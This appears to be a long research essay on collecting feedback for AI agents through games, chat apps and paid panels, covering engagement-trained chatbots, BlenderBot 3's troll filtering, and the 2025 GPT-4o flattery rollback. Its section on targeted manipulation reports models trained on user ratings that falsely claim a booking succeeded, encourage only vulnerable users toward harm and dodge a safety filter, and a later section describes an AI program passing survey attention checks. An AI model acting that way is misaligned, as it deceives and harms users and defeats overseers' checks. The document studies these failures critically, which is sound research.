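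Recruiting the judges may also help. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found a ranking from expert judgements substantially more robust than rankings from public votes, though the expert dataset was also smaller, which may partly explain the difference. This suggests that recruiting players, rather than the games themselves, protected GameArena against fraud. If GameArena opened to the public, a dishonest player could falsely tell a favoured model that it had guessed the right object, or claim that a true statement was a lie.

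Arena now relies less on votes alone. Angelopoulos says its newer Agent Arena measures whether models complete long tasks and how often they make things up. Like GameArena, it is meant to produce results that don't depend on taste, but its tasks are work that users bring to the site, which nobody has to turn into a game.

### An experiment to separate play from pay

Researchers could test whether play itself improves feedback by recruiting one pool of people, paying them all the same hourly rate and randomly assigning each person to a game or a chat window. Both groups would talk to the same models. Anyone could leave early and still receive full pay for the time spent.

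Unlike Chatbot Arena's sessions, GameArena's were games and each had a right answer. A third group would help to explain the result. Its members would think of an object and answer the model's 20 questions, as in Akinator, but the researchers would present this as a task with no winner. Comparing this group with the players would isolate the effect of play.

The researchers should measure how many hours of participants' time each method needs to reproduce a more reliable ranking. They would need two such rankings, one from a large reasoning test and one from which models people choose to keep using, because a reasoning test alone would favour Akinator. They should also include at least ten models, since a correlation of 0.47 or more would then arise by chance only about 4% of the time. With GameArena's five models, the correlation had to be at least 0.8 to be that unlikely.

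Repeating the experiment without pay would show whether volunteers behave the same way. If the players gave better feedback than the people doing the plain task, or stayed longer without pay, a developer would have a reason to build a game. If the two groups did equally well, the benefit would come from having a right answer to check, which a chat window could provide for much less money.

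## What keeps people playing, and what happens when a model is trained on it

Unpaid players can stop at any time, so a game that collects feedback has to give them a reason to keep playing. The longer they play, the more feedback the game produces. Some developers also train the agent itself to keep people engaged. Researchers disagree about whether this improves the agent or only makes it harder for people to stop playing.

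### From one round to a lifetime of play

Von Ahn and Dabbish, who made the ESP game, later proposed a measure for any game with a purpose:

expected yield per player = output per hour × average lifetime play

Average lifetime play is the total time a person spends on a game before quitting for good. The ESP game's reported figures are 233 labels per hour and an average lifetime play of 91 minutes, which gives about 353 labels per player. That is probably too high, because 233 labels an hour is 3.89 a minute, the rate previously reported for a pair of players. Half that rate would give about 177 labels per person. The game's actual totals fall in between, at roughly 250 labels for each of its 200,000 players.

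Under the formula, a game that produces half as many labels an hour is just as useful if people play it for twice as long. Von Ahn and Dabbish chose not to define fun, and called a game successful if people spent enough hours on it.

The 1 / (1 − c) formula for LIGHT's episodes, where c is the continue rate, works for any game played in rounds. Everyone plays the first round, a fraction c plays a second, c² a third, and so on, and these fractions add up to 1 / (1 − c). People play 3.1 rounds on average at a continue rate of 68% and 4.0 at 75%, which is 28% more rounds from the same number of recruits.

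Real players differ in how often they continue, and those who continue more often supply more of the data. Suppose half of them continue after 50% of rounds and the other half after 90%. The first group averages two rounds and the second averages ten, so the overall average is six. A developer who looked only at first rounds would see 70% of players continue and predict an average of 3.3 rounds. Counting every finished round gives a continue rate of 83%, which predicts the correct average.

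In this example, the keen half of the players play ten of every twelve rounds, so an agent trained on every round learns mostly from them. Phrase Detectives is a game in which players label how words in a text refer to one another. Slides about it from Queen Mary University of London call the heaviest contributors whales and the rest minnows.

### Points, personalities and two-minute chats

Points kept some people playing the ESP game. The game had five ranks, and 42% of players with an account had scores within 5,000 points of a rank boundary, though less than 2% of possible scores were that close. Von Ahn and Dabbish concluded that many people kept playing to reach the next rank. That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect if many casual players had low scores and the first boundaries were also low.

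A guessing game from AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, had no leaderboard and attracted far more people. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the game, in which each player chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether the stranger was a person or a language model. In the first month, more than 1.5 million users made over 10 million guesses, an average of nearly seven each, which implies a continue rate of about 85%.

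The game kept moving because players took turns and had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters. The developers left out a leaderboard because they thought it would encourage people to exploit the system. They showed players only how many of their guesses had been right.

Jannai and colleagues relied on variety to bring people back. The bots ran on different language models and had different personalities. One was a witty production worker from Rio de Janeiro who made spelling mistakes. Another was Moses, who wanted company on the way to the promised land and threatened to send locusts if angered. Some bots left the chat when a player offended them. Jannai and colleagues did not compare these features with alternatives, and the game appeared at a time of intense public interest in chatbots. We therefore cannot tell from the total which features worked, or how many people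 were still playing a few months later.

Later versions of the test used other designs. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific to play one five-minute round each, which gave them more control but no evidence about who would have played again. *The Turing Game*, by Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues (2025), puts two people and one chatbot in the same conversation. The people try to identify each other, and the chatbot tries to blend in.

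Players' guesses about whether they are talking to a person or a bot would be a poor guide for training a pleasant character, because a model rewarded for passing as human would learn to swear. In *Human or Not?*, players correctly identified bots in 60% of the games in which they met one, but in only 52.1% when the bot used vulgar language.

Freedom can also attract players and then tire them. Outlook Respawn reported that players liked making up their own questions for the AI-driven suspects in a game by the studio Meaning Machine. Some added that the freedom felt immersive at first but became overwhelming without clearer direction.

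### The weak opponents in PUBG

University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026) reported that AI-controlled opponents had raised playing time in PUBG: Battlegrounds by about 50%. These opponents were bots added in 2020 to give beginners someone they could beat, and were simpler than LLM agents like PUBG Ally, the teammate that Krafton tested in June. Players knew that some matches contained bots, but usually could not tell which opponents were bots until they checked the records afterwards.

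*Interlopers or Catalysts?*, by Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu, followed 3,798 players from December 2019 to August 2020. According to George Mason University's report on the study, *Fake it until they make it* (2026), players who met the bots played 16.7% more games and spent 49.3% more time in the game each week than those who didn't. They also spent 27.7% more time playing with friends.

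Players were not assigned to these groups at random, so the researchers compared how much each group's playing changed over the same weeks, a method called difference-in-differences. They repeated the analysis with players who had similar histories. The study is supported by the fact that the two groups' playing had followed similar trends before the bots arrived, and that no feature of a player's record consistently predicted whether or when that player would meet them.

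But the way players entered the treated group favours the bots. Players joined it by playing a match that contained bots, so they all played at least once that week, while members of the comparison group might not have opened the game. Someone who had already lost interest in PUBG could not join the treated group.

*Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"* reports that in the week when players first met bots, the share of games they played with friends rose by 33.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Over the next eight weeks, the difference was 8 to 11 points. Much of the first jump probably comes from how the researchers defined the group. The smaller difference did not fade over the eight weeks, which is some evidence against a mere novelty effect, but the treated players may simply have been the ones who still liked the game.

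The percentages also need care because they are inconsistent. The appendices show that matches became roughly a fifth shorter for players who met bots. If people played 16.7% more games and each game was shorter, their total time could not have risen by 49.3%. The inconsistency probably comes from taking logarithms of weekly totals that were often zero, which the researchers acknowledge can make percentages unreliable. Using a method designed for counts gives an increase of 78.1% in games, which fits the increase in time much better.

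The bots added about a quarter of a game and two and a half minutes of play a week. This is a large percentage increase because these people had averaged only two or three minutes a week before. We shouldn't expect the same percentage increase from people who already play every evening.

Yang and colleagues attribute the increase to confidence. Beginners who finally eliminate an opponent feel that they are improving and can contribute to a team. The effect was stronger among novices, and all ten players the researchers interviewed said they would rather keep playing after several successful matches than after several failures.

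The appendices suggest that the bots were much worse than the average player, although the University of Florida described them as just a little worse. In the sample, 92.5% of players beat the bots on the researchers' measure of skill, the average distance from which a player eliminated opponents. An agent can therefore keep people playing by losing to them. According to Kwak Min-gu (2026) of iNews24, Krafton's head of game AI research, Seong Jun-sik, told reporters in July that players dislike bots that are too good, so the company is now developing PUBG Ally at a range of skill levels.

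Better opponents can make people play less. In an online racing game, people played less and performed worse when their opponents were controlled by AI rather than by fixed rules. The AI opponents made races more immersive, which encouraged people to keep playing, but also more competitive, which discouraged them.

Players' beliefs about their opponents also matter. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) combined results from nine studies and found that people enjoyed playing against computers less than against other people, by a medium to large margin. Yang expects a win to feel less valuable if the opponent is obviously artificial. Developers who label every agent clearly may therefore get less extra playing time than PUBG did.

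### Chai's bet on engagement

If people keep playing because an agent loses to them, playing time is a poor measure of the agent's skill. It might still be a good measure of how much people enjoy playing with it. In LIGHT, for example, players left a model that was more accurate but duller.

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues made the fullest early case for training on such behaviour in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). They worked at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. They argued that a social chatbot exists to entertain, so the best evidence of its quality is that people keep talking to it and come back. Paying annotators to judge how engaging a reply is would be slow, expensive and difficult.

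The labels for the reward model came from users' ordinary behaviour. One label recorded whether the user kept talking. When a user left, the character's last two replies counted as failures and the earlier ones as successes. Another label counted a reply as a success if the user did not press the app's retry button, which asks for a different reply.

A single label can easily be wrong. For example, Ana may have left because her train arrived. But the researchers had 50 million partial conversations, enough for many such accidents to average out. The reward model was small, with 124 million parameters in the main retention test. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method chose among replies without retraining the chatbot.

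The researchers then assigned new users to a chatbot with one of three reward models or to a chatbot without one, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
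| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The gains grew over the month, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain them. They are relative gains, so if 10 in every 100 users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best reward model would have raised that to 13. Irvine and colleagues do not give the actual retention rate.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. In the test that produced a 30.3% retention gain, conversations were only 16.8% longer. The paper's summary obscures this by saying that conversations up to 70% longer translated into a retention gain of more than 30%. One possible reason longer chats don't bring more users back is that a character can prolong a chat by ending every reply with a question or withholding an answer, and a user may respond to that for an evening without wanting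 to repeat it.

Other results also show that conversation length only loosely tracks the quality of the replies. With the same chatbot, delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by about 3%, and delaying it by two seconds shortened them by 6%. Star ratings were not a much better guide. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84.3% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2% (±2.5 points). One trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding excellent ones.

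Chai's experiment is good evidence that training on users' behaviour can bring more of them back. It doesn't show that users were better off, because the researchers measured only engagement, which a gambling app could also do well on. They didn't ask users whether they were glad of the time they had spent.

When Meta retrained its chatbot characters for engagement, it chose trained annotators over noisy user signals. That is a reason to doubt that playing time can replace human judgement, even for a company that wants people to stay. Using annotators does not remove the worry about users' welfare, since they can also teach a model to be hard to stop using.

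### Flattery at OpenAI

The best-known failure involved ratings rather than time spent. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained in early May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. It also acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

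Before release, a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its release checks, and it went ahead with the release.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But the episode does show why testing a model on a second group of users before release is a weak safeguard. If people tend to reward flattery, they will reward it in that test as well as in the training data.

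A game could have the same problem. Players may give the ferryman a thumbs-up for praising their cleverness, and a developer who trained on those ratings would end up with a ferryman who admires everyone. That would ruin the fun of a game about persuading a stubborn man, and players might eventually leave, whereas users of a companion app might stay with a character that flatters them.

### How a model learns to pick its targets

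In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users reward bad behaviour. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, a user told the model about a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for supporting it. The model had already had safety training and at first almost always gave sensible advice, but within a few training cycles it was encouraging the user.

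Not every real user would reward such advice, so the researchers made most users sensible and a minority gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about them. It gave them harmful encouragement but still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Training on thumbs-up ratings can teach a model to single out users who respond well to harmful encouragement, even if they are a small minority. Suppose such encouragement raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 50 percentage points among the vulnerable 2% of users and lowers it by 50 points among the rest. Giving it to everyone would lower the average thumbs-up rate by 48 points, but giving it only to the vulnerable users would raise the average by one point. Training favours the second policy because it favours any increase in the average.

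Suppose the ferryman is rewarded whenever a player starts another round. Most players ignore a plea to stay, but a few who have mentioned being lonely give in. The ferryman could learn to plead only with them. Ana might play for weeks without seeing this, and the average rating would barely change.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, designed so that harmful answers could earn their approval. Their experiments therefore show what training does with such feedback, not how many people would give it. They admit that one of their settings, in which users enjoyed the results of a harmful choice, was unrealistic. The behaviour appeared in several sizes of Google's Gemma 2 as well as in Llama. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues with real evaluators, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead people about factual questions and computer code.

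A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on most people. It has much more information about a user, from the conversation. Williams and colleagues, who make this comparison, note that annotators lose this protection when they talk to the model themselves. In a game, the player is usually also the judge, and a long role-play session can reveal a good deal about them. Having someone else judge the transcript would reduce the risk that the model learns tricks suited to particular players.

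### Asking later, checking separately and counting less

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. A traveller may thank a chatbot for a booking that does not exist and discover the mistake only at the airport. Chai's results support the general idea, since different reward models did best on conversation length and on retention after a month. But retention still measures engagement, and users who have left for good rarely answer questionnaires. A later rating also cannot reveal a harm that the user never notices.

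Developers can also measure quality separately from approval. Williams and colleagues used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations with harmful answers from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to talk users out of travelling, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Both a filter and the user are less likely to catch this.

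Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data worked even less well. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the model still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations, although it scored better on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, those tests showed no difference between the trained model and the original. Having the model write out its reasoning also helped little, because its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice, usually by citing the user's well-being.

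These results suggest that developers should look for problems in the conversations used for training, especially those with people the model might have learned to treat differently. In a game, a reviewer could start with the longest sessions and check whether the character pleaded with the player to stay, made leaving feel unkind, or kept withholding the end of the story. If such behaviour were rare, it would not show up in average scores across all players.

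Limits on play could remove part of the incentive. *Human or Not?* ended every chat after two minutes, so a bot couldn't prolong it, but people could start as many new chats as they liked. A developer who doesn't want to send players away could instead limit how many of each person's rounds count towards training. Neither Chai's study nor the experiments by Williams and colleagues tested this.

In the earlier example, half the players continue 50% of the time and half continue 90% of the time. If only each person's first three rounds count, the more persistent half's share of the data falls from 83% to 61%, and the agent gains nothing by persuading anyone to play a fourth. But the average player would then supply 2.2 usable rounds instead of six, so the developer would need about 2.7 times as many players to collect the same amount of data.

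## Whether players' feedback is careful, sincere and representative

The users who rewarded ChatGPT's flattery were probably sincere. Other people click without reading or try to teach a model something wrong for fun, and a developer who opens an agent to the public collects their feedback along with everyone else's. Careful, honest players can also mislead a developer if their views differ from those of the people who will use the agent.

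### Thumbs up, thumbs down and trolls

In August 2022, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website, where adults in the United States could talk to it about anything. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes how the site gathered feedback. Each of the bot's messages had thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons. Users who chose thumbs-down saw a menu of five reasons: the message was off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, like spam, or bad in some other way. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

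*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses 227,637 conversations from the first fifteen weeks. Although 31% of users gave feedback, they rated fewer than one in twenty of the bot's messages. About 30% of participants attacked the bot or sent it toxic messages, though the researchers admit that this figure depends on a loose definition. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, so two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length.

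To check the users' ratings, the researchers paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the same messages, three to each message.

| Users' reaction to the bot's message | Share that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|
| Liked | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Disliked, other reason | 70.5% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.4% |

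Thumbs-down ratings were more informative than thumbs-up ratings, which added little because most messages were good anyway. But the crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with over half the messages that users had called nonsensical. Some of those users were probably careless or joking. Others may have been right, since the person who asked a question knows better than a stranger what the answer should have covered.

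People who abused the bot could still give honest feedback about it. Crowdworkers rated only 45.5% of users' messages good in adversarial conversations, against 75.4% in the rest. But when users in adversarial conversations complained that a reply was off topic, crowdworkers agreed about as often as they did with politer users. Discarding all feedback from rude users would therefore lose many honest complaints.

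### Judging a user by everyone else's answers

In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for a better way to separate helpful users ("helpers") from careless and malicious ones ("trolls"). They took messages already known to be safe or offensive and assigned them to simulated users, half of whom were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A model trained on all these labels made errors on 31% of a clean test set, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the helpers' labels.

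The researchers' methods all start by checking each label against the others. They divided the data into parts, and for each part they trained a model on all the other parts and had it predict the labels in that one. Each message's prediction therefore came from a model that had never seen that message's label. A large gap between the prediction and the user's label was a warning sign.

Removing each label that disagreed with the prediction cut the error rate from 31% to 19%. Removing all labels from users who disagreed too often cut it only to 23%, because even trolls were right some of the time. Doing both cut it to 12%. The researchers knew who the trolls were, so they could also simulate a perfect filter, which would have cut the error rate to 8%.

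They also tried a gentler method that gives every label a trust score:

trust = α × agreement on this label + (1 − α) × average agreement on the user's labels

Agreement is the probability the model gives the label the user chose, and α sets how much the single label counts. If α is 0.5 and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to one of Ana's labels but only 0.3 to her labels on average, that label's trust score is 0.6. The researchers keep the label if its score is above their threshold. This method left an error rate of 15%. On 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, it was also better at finding poor messages than a method that assessed each message separately.

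The best filter caught 83% of the wrong labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were wrong. All the methods failed against "gaslight trolls", who send only subtly offensive messages and mark every one as safe. With these trolls, the error rate was 21% without a filter and 28% with the best filter from the other tests. Ju and colleagues suggest that the model had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from.

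Filtering improved accuracy only slightly on the trial's real ratings. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs up and down, and it predicted the crowdworkers' verdicts with 80.7% accuracy. Removing unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels, about a quarter as much data, reached 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. The test favoured the crowdworker labels because it used only messages on which three crowdworkers had agreed.

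The users' ratings were more useful than one might expect from those figures. On a smaller version of the chatbot, training directly on the ratings raised the share of good replies from 83.3% to 85.1%. The researchers then tried using the ratings to train a reward model, which labeled all the bot's messages. Training the chatbot on those labels instead raised the share to 89.5%. Adding the crowdworkers' labels and existing safety data to the reward model's training added only one more percentage point. All these shares come from the researchers' own reward model, so they are less reliable than human judgments. For the full-sized chatbot, which learned from both users and crowdworkers, the share of replies evaluated as good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%.

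Agreement with other people is good evidence of honesty when a question has a right answer. Most people can agree on whether a message contains an insult, but they are less likely to agree on whether a ferryman may lie to calm a frightened passenger. A filter based on agreement would treat a player with an unusual view as a troll. A developer who wants to learn about values could use such a filter to find people who contradict themselves or answer at random, but should keep those who only disagree with the majority.

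### Sorting complaints instead of users

More recent studies mostly examine what users write next and whether each reaction is usable. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two large collections of chats for signs that a user was dissatisfied. Training on the content of the complaints improved a model's answers to short questions written by researchers, but not to longer, more complex ones.

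*WildReward* (2026) sorts users' reactions into five levels of satisfaction and trains a reward model on about 186,000 of them. The method counts a neutral follow-up question as mild approval if it is on the same subject as a nearby message of approval, and drops the remaining ambiguous reactions. The researchers also treat some complaints as noise, because users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. In these cases the developer, rather than the user, decides whether the refusal was correct.

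In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) make the strongest case for using such complaints. They used one language model to find complaints in real chats and another to decide whether each complaint would apply to everyone who asked the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction is useful to that user but would be wrong for most others. The second model decided that only 47.9% of the complaints would apply to everyone. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions.

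The researchers then asked models to improve the faulty answers, with and without the complaint. In one experiment they had planted the errors themselves, so they knew what a correct answer required. The share of errors fixed rose from 86.3% without the complaint to 95.6% with it for a large model, and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. With complaints from real chats, the large model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

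The results from real chats are weaker, because a language model judged whether each complaint had been dealt with, and it agreed with human checkers only slightly better than chance. Agreement was high on the planted errors. But when an AI judge compared two answers written by the large model, only one of which had fixed the planted error, it chose the right one just 54.6% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have underrated user feedback by relying on such judges.

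None of these methods can detect whether a user is lying. They also learned from fixed collections of old conversations. Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a model that keeps learning while people use it, but did not test one. Trolls could see which of their tricks had worked on such a model and try them again, which they can't do with a fixed collection.

### When a lie is a good move

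Games make sincerity harder to judge. Suppose Ana tells the ferryman that her daughter is ill on the far bank. She has no daughter, but the story might get her across the river. Her line is a good demonstration for an agent that has to play desperate travellers, but it isn't evidence that she approves of lying or would want an assistant to lie for her. Her ratings can be hard to interpret too. If she gives the ferryman a thumbs-down for seeing through the story, she may think he is a poorly played character or just be complaining that she lost.

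In the game *Human or Not?*, players guessed whether a stranger was a person or a bot, and they often pretended to be bots themselves. The developers tried to discourage this by never telling players what their partners had guessed. When the partner was a real person, players still guessed correctly only 73% of the time. Jannai and colleagues suggest a ranking that would penalise players whom others mistook for bots, though they expect this to create new biases and strategies.

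Other players insulted their partners on purpose. They assumed that a bot would stay polite and a person would get angry, so they used rudeness to test which they had met. A troll filter trained on ordinary conversation could remove these players even though they were playing well, and it would miss a player who lied politely throughout.

People also treat machines differently from other people, even when real money is involved. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) found that people playing five economic games that tested trust, cooperation and fairness made choices that lowered payoffs more often when their partner was an AI system. *The art of compensation* (2024) summarises a review of more than 90 experiments, which found that people become more selfish with artificial players and try to exploit them. An agent that learned manners by imitating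 its players could therefore pick up the manners people use with machines.

If a developer tells players that their choices will train an AI system, the players choose differently. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university. In an earlier experiment with 213 people, those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work.

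Treiman and colleagues take the change as a warning that people's behaviour is not unbiased training data. This bias is a problem for a developer who wants to predict how people bargain. But the informed players may be the better source for learning about values, because someone who gives up money to teach a machine fairness may be showing what they want from it more clearly than someone who accepts a bad offer.

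The simplest remedy is to ask some questions outside the game. After the crossing, the program could tell Ana that the round is over and ask whether a ferryman who treated a real traveller that way would have acted well. Her answer would no longer affect her score. The developer could still use what she says during the game to improve the characters, but treat only her answers outside it as evidence of what she thinks is right.

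### AI programs among paid participants

Participants paid to answer questions have less reason to play a part, but some of them may not be people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes online surveys by itself. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the answers for an invented person with a particular age, income and home state, while other software moved the mouse and typed with plausible mistakes. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question asked people to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also matched its answers to the invented person's education, naming 95.5% of state capitals correctly when that person had a postgraduate degree and 30% when they had not finished high school.

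Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that a program's ability to finish a survey when given the link does not show that it could survive on a labour platform, where it would need an account, a history of credible work, and a way past checks that compare behaviour across many studies. They also distinguish these programs from people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer. These distinctions are fair, though one of the five authors works for Prolific, the platform several of the game studies used, and another has advised it.

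Four studies from 2026 give a better idea of how common the problem is. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried twelve tests on AI agents and on 211 people they met in person. They kept the five that caught many agents and very few people, then used them on seven platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded typing and pasting during a survey about drones in the summer of 2025. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared people's ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records.

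| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed at least one of five tests for AI | 41% | 6% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Suspected automatic programs | 11–16% | 1% or less on all platforms but Mechanical Turk |
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents who seemed to have used a language model to write answers | 83.7% | 8% |
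| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions that ChatGPT had helped with | not studied | 1% |

All three studies that covered Mechanical Turk found it much worse than the alternatives. GLEE, the large comparison of people with language models at bargaining, recruited all its human players on Mechanical Turk. A repeat of GLEE would need stronger checks or another platform. Zhang and colleagues report that Mechanical Turk has not accepted new customers since the end of July 2026.

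The low figures for Prolific warrant caution because the company paid for the study of ten platforms and developed the detector it used. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood told the site that outsiders could not verify the claims because Prolific had not let them examine the detector. But Zhang and colleagues, using their own tests, found a failure rate on Prolific that was not significantly higher than the 2.4% among people they had watched take the survey.

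A determined cheat could still get past the tests. One expert, who knew all of them in advance, built an agent that Zhang and colleagues never detected. The agent took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that took people about eight, and it cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Nobody would use it to earn money at that cost, but someone who wanted to change a study's result might, and the cost will probably fall.

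People who answer with a chatbot's help are harder to count. Xu and Malkin had only about 50 participants in each group and could not be certain who had used a model. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but some of them may have copied the question without pasting in an AI's answer.

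Sehgal and colleagues had more direct evidence, from 712,930 submissions by 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these people, 68.4% had used it on a study at some point, but they had used it for only 1% of submissions. The true rate of AI use may be higher, because three quarters of them also regularly used other AI services, and the researchers did not see those conversations. In over half of the affected submissions, ChatGPT had supplied a personal answer, such as an opinion or preference. A developer who pays people to say which character they like would therefore collect some answers that came from ChatGPT.

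As with trolling, most of the affected submissions came from a few people. The 5% of workers with the most produced 64% of them, and without those workers the rate would have been 0.4%. Platforms could therefore reduce the problem considerably by checking each worker's record across many studies. At present, these submissions have little effect on workers' pay. Researchers approved 99.6% of them, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly banned AI.

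Carelessness may still be a larger problem than the use of AI. The study of ten platforms found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform had several times the effect of AI programs or AI help. Unpaid players have no wages to gain by having AI do the work, but a leaderboard or a valuable prize would give them another reason to use it. They could delegate a conversation with a game character, such as a ferryman, about as easily as a survey question.

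### Who ends up in the sample

Even if all the players are real people answering sincerely, they may not be representative. Supporters of games argue that games attract a wider range of people than laboratory studies do. *Using games to understand the mind* (2024) argues this for psychology, because games are fun and attract many more participants. Salouhou (2026) cites a survey of evolutionary psychology journals in which 80% of the samples were Western and 13% came from Asia, and recommends using video games to reach the people these samples leave out.

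The games and chatbots that have collected feedback on AI agents have reached a much narrower range of people. BlenderBot 3 was open only to adults in the United States. LIGHT advertised to people who already liked gaming or role-playing. *Human or Not?* accepted only Latin letters and emojis, to encourage people to write in English. It also required no registration, which made it easy to join but left Jannai and colleagues with little idea of who had played. They couldn't have worked this out from general figures on who plays video games, because a shooting game and a two-minute chat attract different people.

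Paid panels have more information about their members, but their samples also depend on who responds. In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues opened a survey to Prolific workers in three countries without setting quotas. The platform had 101,954 active workers in the United States, 53,504 in Britain and 12,785 in Canada. Britons were 32% of that pool but 71% of the 2,500 respondents, possibly because of the time of day when the survey opened. About 63% of respondents said they used ChatGPT at least once a week, although the researchers had not selected for experience with AI.

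Researchers can set quotas to avoid accidentally unrepresentative samples. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including one sample matched to the British census and another to the American one. Participants first described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model, then talked to models and rated the answers. The researchers focused on values and cultural controversies, where they expected people to disagree, and gave participants no guidelines on what made a good answer.

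PRISM also links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. If a model's answer about religion gets a low rating, a developer can check whether other people of the same age or from the same country also disliked it. A troll filter would delete some of these ratings as errors, and averaging would hide them. Disagreement is common even on less sensitive subjects. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that more than half the complaints in ordinary chats applied only to some users.

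PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, and the British and American samples leave fewer for the others. PRISM can show that people disagree about a model's answers, and it can describe opinion in Britain and the United States reasonably well. It can't show what Kenyans or Indonesians in general think, particularly those who don't speak English or don't work on a labour platform.

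### Reweighting the players

When a sample has too many people of one kind, researchers can correct for this afterwards by post-stratification. They divide the sample into groups, find each group's share of the target population, and weight each group by that share.

The following figures are invented. Suppose 1,000 players judge whether the ferryman was right to refuse a passenger who could not pay. Of these players, 800 are young and 200 are older. Among the young players 70% approve, and among the older ones 40% do. The overall approval rate is

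0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

In the population that the developer cares about, only 40% of people are young. Using the population's shares instead gives

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%

The developer might have announced that nearly two thirds of people approved, when opinion was almost evenly divided.

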